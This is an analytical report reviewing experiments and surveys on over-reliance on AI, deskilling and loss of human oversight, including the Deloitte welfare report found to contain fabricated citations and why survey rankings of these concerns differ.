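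The survey measured only what people said about their own effort, although news coverage often treated the result as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. A worker may report less effort because the AI did a dull part of the task and left her judgement intact. Another may report careful thinking and still miss an obvious mistake. Since Lee and colleagues asked each person only once, they also couldn't tell whether confidence in AI reduces thinking or whether people who think less about a task are more willing to trust AI with it.

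Experiments that measure performance suggest that people's impressions of their own performance are unreliable. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident with ChatGPT, although about half of its answers were wrong. Answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be right, but their confidence was no higher on puzzles where the AI was accurate than on those where it was faulty. People can also underestimate their abilities. The radiotherapy staff felt that their skills were fading while their plans stayed within acceptable limits, but without a proper test, the extent of any decline is unknown.

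### Failures of checking at work

Workplace records could show how often these problems occur outside experiments, but few organisations keep suitable ones. The entries in Chambers and colleagues' 2025 review for the Health and Safety Executive describe how firms use AI and what could go wrong. They don't count how often someone followed bad advice or compare workers' skills before and after their firms adopted AI. The review is good evidence that AI has reached work where mistakes can injure people, but it can't show whether judgement there has declined.

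When an organisation fails to check its work, the failure usually becomes public only if an outsider notices it. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his university on a subject outside her field.

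Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version, published that October, removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. It also disclosed that the team had used a generative AI system. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

The authors, anyone who reviewed their work at Deloitte, and the officials who accepted the report all had the chance to find these errors. None of them needed rare expertise, because looking up a reference takes a minute or two. The case is therefore a failure to check, which is how over-reliance appears in practice, and not evidence that consultants have lost a skill. Rudge, however, did use expertise, because he knew the field well enough to find the book implausible before looking it up. People worried about deskilling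 want to preserve that kind of knowledge.

One case doesn't show how common such failures are. Invented references are also easier to catch than bad reasoning, since anyone can check whether a book exists. If a consultant accepts a weak argument from an AI, a reader may simply blame the consultant's poor judgement.

### Which fears the evidence supports

| Fear | Task | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
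| Over-reliance | Diagnosing written cases, solving puzzles | One session | People did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and in the puzzles worse than people working alone |
| Deskilling | Colonoscopy | Three months in Poland, longer in Norway | Detection without AI fell in Poland but showed no clear change in Norway |
| Deskilling | Planning radiotherapy | One year | Some staff reported being slower without AI, but nobody measured it properly |
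| Failure to form judgement | Learning a programming library | About an hour | People who learned with AI scored 17 points lower on a quiz |

The fear of over-reliance has the strongest support. Professionals and members of the public follow wrong AI advice on questions with a correct answer, even after training in AI or with money at stake. However, the same people often do better overall with AI when it is usually right, and Almog's workers would have gained by relying on it more. The experiments therefore give more support to the fear that people can't reliably tell good advice from bad than to the fear that they accept everything. Chanda and colleagues similarly conclude that their physicians were selective about the advice they followed, but not selective enough.

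There is some evidence, though not conclusive, that people who use AI become less skilled at reading images over a few months. The evidence that they become less skilled at planning treatment over a year rests on self-reports. There is good evidence that people can learn less in an hour when AI does the work, but almost none about whether they fail to form judgement over a career. None of these studies followed anyone for three years, which is how long it took the factory's manager to lose her ability to recognise a dangerous vibration by ear. Most also tested tasks with a known answer, because researchers can score those. Decisions that require someone to weigh safety against cost are the hardest to test, and they are also the ones people most want humans to keep making.

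## Why the concern ranks high in some surveys and not in others

In most surveys of professionals that listed over-reliance or lost skills as an option, the concern ranked first or close to first. In other surveys from the same period, respondents ranked privacy, false output or scams higher. People do follow wrong advice from AI, but that doesn't explain why the rankings differ. The difference could come from the questions, the respondents, or both.

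### Surveys in which other risks lead

Vistra's *AI anxiety outranks economic concerns as top business risk* (2025) gives results from 251 senior decision-makers at mid-sized American companies. Among those already using AI systems from outside suppliers, 49% identified data security as their most urgent risk and 55% cited data protection as their biggest compliance concern. The compliance result is weak evidence of how much they worry about losing judgement, because few regulations require a company to maintain its staff's judgement. Vistra's announcement doesn't list the answer options for the question about urgent risks, so loss of judgement may not have been among them. The concern was relevant to these executives, since 72% of all respondents said they used AI for strategic decisions.

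In finance, Computer Weekly's *Global study reveals biggest risks of AI in finance sector* ranks data privacy and hallucinations as the top risks. The original study, Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers 628 organisations: 203 fintechs (technology-based finance firms), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 companies that sell AI to the industry, and 130 regulators. They volunteered between October 2025 and January 2026, many through partner networks and LinkedIn, so this is a convenience sample.

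"Loss of human oversight & collective forgetting" ranked third among the 22 risks in that study, selected by 51% of all respondents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses "collective forgetting" to mean that an organisation automates a process and then no longer remembers how to run it by hand in a crisis. The option therefore covers both weak oversight and a kind of deskilling.

| Risk | Type | Finance firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
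|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | Technical | 74% | 65% | 80% |
| Hallucinations and unreliable output | Technical | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Loss of human oversight and collective forgetting | Systemic | 55% | 51% | 42% |
| Cyber and operational resilience | Systemic | 46% | 32% | 59% |

Computer Weekly opened with the figures for regulators, the group least worried about oversight. Cambridge Judge Business School's own news item, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, lists opaque models and market abuse among the other top risks but not loss of oversight, which more respondents chose (51%) than chose market abuse (44%) or opacity (42%).

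The public's worries look different again. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports on 403 American adults who rated 16 worries one at a time in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Giving AI more and more control came seventh, but the next 12 worries after the top three scored so closely that this rank means little. No item covered losing skills or relying too much on AI at work. The top three worries also concern what criminals and governments might do with AI, so an employer asking about its own staff would have little reason to include them.

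### The wording and length of the list

The surveys support the idea that the concern's rank depends on the options respondents are given. It should rank high when it has its own option, lower when it is listed alongside other widely held concerns, and not appear at all when the sponsor leaves it out. The British government's list of barriers had no such option, and over-reliance came up only in the longer interviews. Resume Now's respondents ranked lost skills first on one list and a similar worry third on another.

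In the finance study, a risk's percentage also depended on how many other risks were on its list. The charts list eight technical risks and 13 systemic ones, and respondents apparently picked up to five from each list. Finance firms picked an average of 3.6 technical risks and 3.9 systemic ones, so the average technical risk got 45% and the average systemic risk only 30%. More firms picked data privacy (74%) than loss of oversight (55%), but loss of oversight was picked 1.8 times as often as the average systemic risk, while data privacy was picked 1.6 times as often as the average technical risk.

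So privacy's 19-point lead may be due in large part to the shorter list. The comparison is rough, because the systemic list includes risks that hardly anyone chose, such as climate, which lower its average. But loss of oversight led the systemic list among finance firms, and a study that asked only about systemic risks would have reported a very different main finding.

The list of answer options can't explain differences between people who answered the same question. Among traditional financial institutions, 60% chose loss of oversight, compared with 42% of regulators. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to produce an 18-point gap.

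### What the sponsor sells

A sponsor that sells training, human expertise or tools for reviewing AI output gains from a finding that people should stay in charge. If this incentive drives the results, such sponsors should find more worry about losing human judgement than researchers with nothing to sell.

RepRisk, for example, has a commercial interest in finding that people value human judgement, because it sells data on companies' misconduct that AI collects and human analysts check. Its *AI alone isn't enough* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with Oxford Economics, of more than 500 top executives at financial institutions. Over two-thirds said that, for important risk and investment decisions, they most trusted data from providers that combine AI with human experts. AI-only providers attracted the most distrust. RepRisk notes that the findings match its own approach.

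The executives may well be right, but 73% already used combined providers, and 28% used AI-only ones, so many were endorsing something they had already bought. They were also judging the quality of data. Their main complaints about AI were false alarms, missed cases and methods they couldn't inspect, and an executive can have all of these complaints without expecting anyone's judgement to decline.

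A sponsor can also shape the headline by adding answers together. Human Resources Director's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes a poll by the company Connext Global of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work. In it, 70% defined reliable AI as AI with a person in the loop. Half of these meant only "light review", while the other half meant "dedicated oversight", which involves much more human judgement.

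However, the worry also appears in surveys without such a sponsor. The finance study came from a university centre with support from the British Foreign Office, and more than half of its firms chose loss of oversight. Henley Business School found that dependence was British workers' top concern about using AI, and respondents to a Pew Research Center survey raised the erosion of human abilities without being given a list of concerns. Commercial interests therefore can't have created the worry. They more plausibly affect which surveys exist and which questions they include. Vistra, for example, sells help with regulatory compliance and asked about compliance. To test this properly, an independent researcher would need to put a sponsor's exact question to the same kind of respondents, which none of these studies did.

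### Professional identity and status

People whose status depends on their expertise have more to lose if AI makes that expertise look ordinary. If this explanation is right, experts will worry more than other people, and senior staff more than junior staff.

Some results fit an explanation based on status. Older lawyers were far more likely than young ones to name the loss of professional skill development as their top concern. Traditional financial institutions worried somewhat more than fintechs (60% against about 51%), though chance could account for that gap. But among workers asked about their own dependence on AI, Generation Z reported more of it than average. The age pattern seems to depend on whether the question is about the profession's future or the respondent's own habits, a difference that status alone doesn't predict.

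*Humans at the Helm of AI*, a survey HFS Research carried out with the technology services company Altimetrik, also provides evidence about status. It asked 505 senior executives at very large companies what most keeps employees from gaining confidence in using AI, and 52% chose "perceived stigma or fear of being replaced". HFS Research sometimes presents this as what employees feel, but executives gave the answers. The option also combines stigma with fear of replacement, although an employee may be ashamed to use AI without expecting to lose her job to it.

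Status clearly affects behaviour. The freelancers in Almog's study rejected good advice from AI when a reviewer could see whether they took it. But they were protecting their image as competent, which is different from fearing that judgement will disappear. Senior professionals might also worry more simply because they have seen judgement prevent problems. These surveys can't separate that reason from concern about status, so the status explanation is plausible but poorly tested.

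### Personal liability for errors

People have good reason to fear approving a mistake they will have to answer for. If liability drives the worry, it should be stronger among those who expect to be blamed than among those who can pass the blame on.

Experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggest that when a person and an AI system commit a moral wrong together, responsibility shifts towards the person. This happened whether participants were judging themselves or somebody else. The paper's explanation is that people see the AI as constrained and the human as free to act. The finding agrees with Elish's account of operators who took the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented.

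The finance study offers a partial test of this explanation, because respondents also said who should bear primary responsibility when AI causes harm. Among regulators, 38% named the regulated institution, compared with 18% of finance firms and 16% of AI vendors. Regulators were more likely than firms to hold firms responsible, and firms worried more about loss of oversight than regulators did, which fits the explanation. The vendors' answers are harder to explain, because 51% of them chose loss of oversight even though hardly anyone in any group wanted to make vendors directly liable.

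Liability has a bigger weakness as an explanation of rankings. A firm is also liable for leaking customers' data or acting on false information, and regulators can fine firms that break data protection law. Fear of liability should therefore raise concern about privacy and inaccuracy as well as loss of judgement. It may help to explain why all three score highly in finance, but it does not explain why loss of judgement ranks first among safety professionals and third in the finance study.

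### Experience of one's own use

Some people may worry because they have noticed a change in themselves. In that case, heavy users of AI should be more concerned than people who have barely tried it.

Some users do report such a change. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) describes a survey by Middlesex University researchers of 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States. About six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking", and participants reported less confidence in their own reasoning. PsyPost reports that many people interviewed by the researcher Gerlich were concerned about their growing dependence on AI, and that some younger users admitted they rarely questioned its recommendations.

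But the worry is also common among people with little experience. Few respondents to the 2026 Astutis survey actively used AI in their safety work, yet over-reliance came first among their concerns, so most of the people who chose it can't have been drawing on experience of using AI in that work. In the Clearer Thinking study, how much people said they knew about AI did not predict how concerned they were, though knowing about a technology isn't the same as using it every day.

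The finance study is weak evidence of the opposite. Finance firms worried more about oversight than regulators did, and 81% of the firms had adopted AI to some degree, while 48% of the regulators were still exploring it or not using it at all. Regulators and firms differ in many other ways, so the difference in worry could easily have another cause. Experience with AI probably makes the worry more vivid, but people without that experience plainly worry too.

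### The belief that other people are easier to mislead

The third-person effect is people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Applied to AI, it would lead respondents to worry more about other people losing their judgement than about losing their own.

The Clearer Thinking study comes close to testing this, because the same people rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Of these, 43% were more concerned for society, 2.4% were more concerned for themselves, and the rest gave equal ratings. But a person can reasonably worry more about society without feeling superior to it. For example, misinformation that doesn't fool her might still swing an election whose result affects her.

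Researchers show the same pattern when discussing their own work. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of academics' use of language models, found that respondents trusted themselves to use AI for small, low-risk tasks such as editing but feared that others would let it write whole papers. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) likewise traces fears about AI-written messages to a difference between what people expect of themselves and what they expect of others.

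*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of workers in Resume Now's June 2026 poll rely on human judgement first when making a decision at work. That figure combines the 74% who start with their own judgement and the 23% who start by asking colleagues or managers. *No AI takeover* (Human Resources Director, 2026) gives the sample as 1,006 employed American adults. In Resume Now's October 2025 survey, 57% had named over-reliance reducing human skills as a major issue for the workforce. If the same share of the June sample held that view, at least 54% of the sample would both say they put human judgement first and consider over-reliance a major problem for the workforce.

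The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A quarter of respondents didn't use AI at work, so they could not have started with it. The question also covered only the first step, and a manager can form her own view, ask a chatbot, and drop her view when the chatbot disagrees. When the poll asked about a conflict between AI and a coworker, 28% said they would follow the AI.

O'Bannon writes that workers "double down on human judgment" when the stakes rise, but the poll's figures don't show this. When a decision was urgent and important, the share of workers who said they rely most on their own judgement fell to 60%, while the share naming colleagues rose to 33% and the share naming AI rose to 7%. Human sources together fell from 97% to 93%. The change is small, but Bainbridge's work on operators under time pressure gives reason to fear a shift in this direction.

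People's accounts of how they check AI output are also less reassuring. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, based on a survey of 1,012 employed Americans in December 2025, only 40% said they review AI output every time. Another 18% said they usually trust it as it is, and 17% review it only when something seems off, which can miss errors that aren't obvious. The company doesn't say whether the majority of respondents, who had never used AI for work, also answered this question.

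Workers can also misjudge their own abilities. Trade and Industry Development's *74% of Workers Think They Can Spot AI-Generated Content* covers another Resume Now survey, in which 48% got it wrong. If both figures describe the same people, at least 22% were confident and mistaken.

People's fear for others can't come from overestimating how many use AI, at least for writing messages. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) guessed that about 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, while 45.7% of the participants themselves had done so in the past two weeks. They thought people close to them, including colleagues, were less likely to do it than Americans in general.

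The June poll also asked workers whether their trust in their coworkers' work had changed over the past year. It had stayed the same for 75%, risen for 18% and fallen for 8%. Workers who believed AI was misleading the people around them would presumably trust those people's work less, so the "others" whom respondents worry about may be mostly strangers. That would match the British firms that feared over-reliance across society but seldom in their own business.

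Young workers may be an exception. In a survey led by Wharton business school researchers and covered by Fortune (2026), members of Generation Z thought AI was harming their colleagues' thinking. Lira Luttges, quoted in the article, suggests they may see themselves as expert users, because most people believe they are better than average.

This explanation has the most support of those that concern respondents rather than questionnaires. But none of the surveys covered here asked people both how likely they were to accept a wrong answer from AI and how likely their colleagues were, so it is impossible to say how much of the worry comes from people overrating their own judgement relative to their colleagues'.

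### Whether weak safeguards make the fear reasonable

All six explanations treat the worry as unfounded, but people may also rank it highly because they have seen how little support human oversight has. If so, organisations with weaker oversight arrangements should worry more. In the American safety survey, organisations less ready for AI were indeed more worried about over-reliance than the sample as a whole.

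Executives surveyed by HFS Research described some weak arrangements for governing AI. When asked for the top three ways of building trust in AI, 53% included human review and 48% included tools that explain AI's output. The report calls human review the "primary governance mechanism" of 53% of organisations, which overstates the result because the question asked for three answers. On another question, only 18% said that leaders and teams can see clearly how AI arrives at decisions.

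Across all the organisations surveyed, 18% have clear visibility into the AI's reasoning and 53% rely on human review. Even if every organisation with clear visibility also relied on review, about two-thirds of those relying on review (35 / 53) would still lack a clear view of the reasoning they approve. That is a serious problem, although another 26% of the sample receive explanations that experts interpret for them, which may be good enough for some decisions.

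HFS Research also emphasises that human judgement "ultimately prevails" in only 26% of organisations when it differs from AI. In most of the others, the outcome is decided by joint review or depends on the department, and people presumably take part in both cases. AI's recommendation usually carries more weight, or is followed automatically, in 15% of organisations. Human judgement also shouldn't always prevail. Almog's freelancers, for example, overruled an AI that was more accurate than they were.

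In the same survey, 16% of executives were very concerned that employees may rely too heavily on AI, and 30% were somewhat concerned. HFS Research reports this as nearly half of leaders saying that employees already defer to AI when a decision needs human judgement, which is a stronger claim than the question supports. The concern does have a basis, since 79% of the executives said their average employee gets fewer than ten hours of AI training a year.

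Half of the finance firms used methods to explain their models' output, 27% did not, and the rest were unsure or thought the question didn't apply. Yet 79% of regulators rated such explanations as important or critical to their objectives.

Deloitte announced that 60% of executives use AI in decision-making but "only 5% say they manage it well". The 5% figure on safeguards needs correcting, because the survey asked about a broader topic. According to the underlying chapter, by Mallon, Duda and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the future of human decision-making*, respondents said how important it was to address AI's implications for decision-making and leadership, including skills, accountability and the balance between people and machines. They then said how far their organisation had got. Of the respondents, 64% recognised the importance, 62% had efforts under way and 5% were making great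 progress.

An organisation can manage AI well without making great progress, because it may have settled its rules years ago and have little left to do. One that started from nothing last month may be making a great deal of progress. The 60% and the 5% may also come from different people, because Deloitte supplemented its survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries with separate surveys of workers, managers and executives. The figures support the more modest claim that many executives use AI for decisions and few organisations think they are far ahead in adapting to it, which is still enough to make concern about oversight reasonable.

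### Why over-reliance and inaccuracy are hard to rank

Surveys list inaccurate output and over-reliance as separate risks, but much of the harm requires both, since a wrong output often does no damage until somebody accepts it. If a bank's AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and staff accept half of its mistakes, 5% of cases end in an error. Halving either number cuts this to 2.5%. It therefore makes little sense to ask which risk causes more of the harm, though the bank can still ask which would be cheaper to reduce.

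Two employees who fear the same event may therefore tick different options. An employee who has seen careful colleagues struggle with a bad system might choose inaccuracy, while one who has seen careless colleagues use a decent system might choose over-reliance. In the finance study, 70% of firms chose hallucinations and 55% chose loss of oversight, so at least a quarter chose both. The 15-point gap doesn't show that firms consider careless checking a smaller problem than false output.

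The two risks also affect each other. According to PsyPost, people with more trust in technology were more likely to follow faulty suggestions in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A more accurate system tends to earn more trust, so it may make fewer mistakes while staff accept a larger share of them. Suppose the bank reads that hallucinations outrank loss of oversight and buys a system that is wrong in only 5% of cases. If its staff then accept every answer, 5% of cases still end in an error, and the staff no longer practise finding errors.
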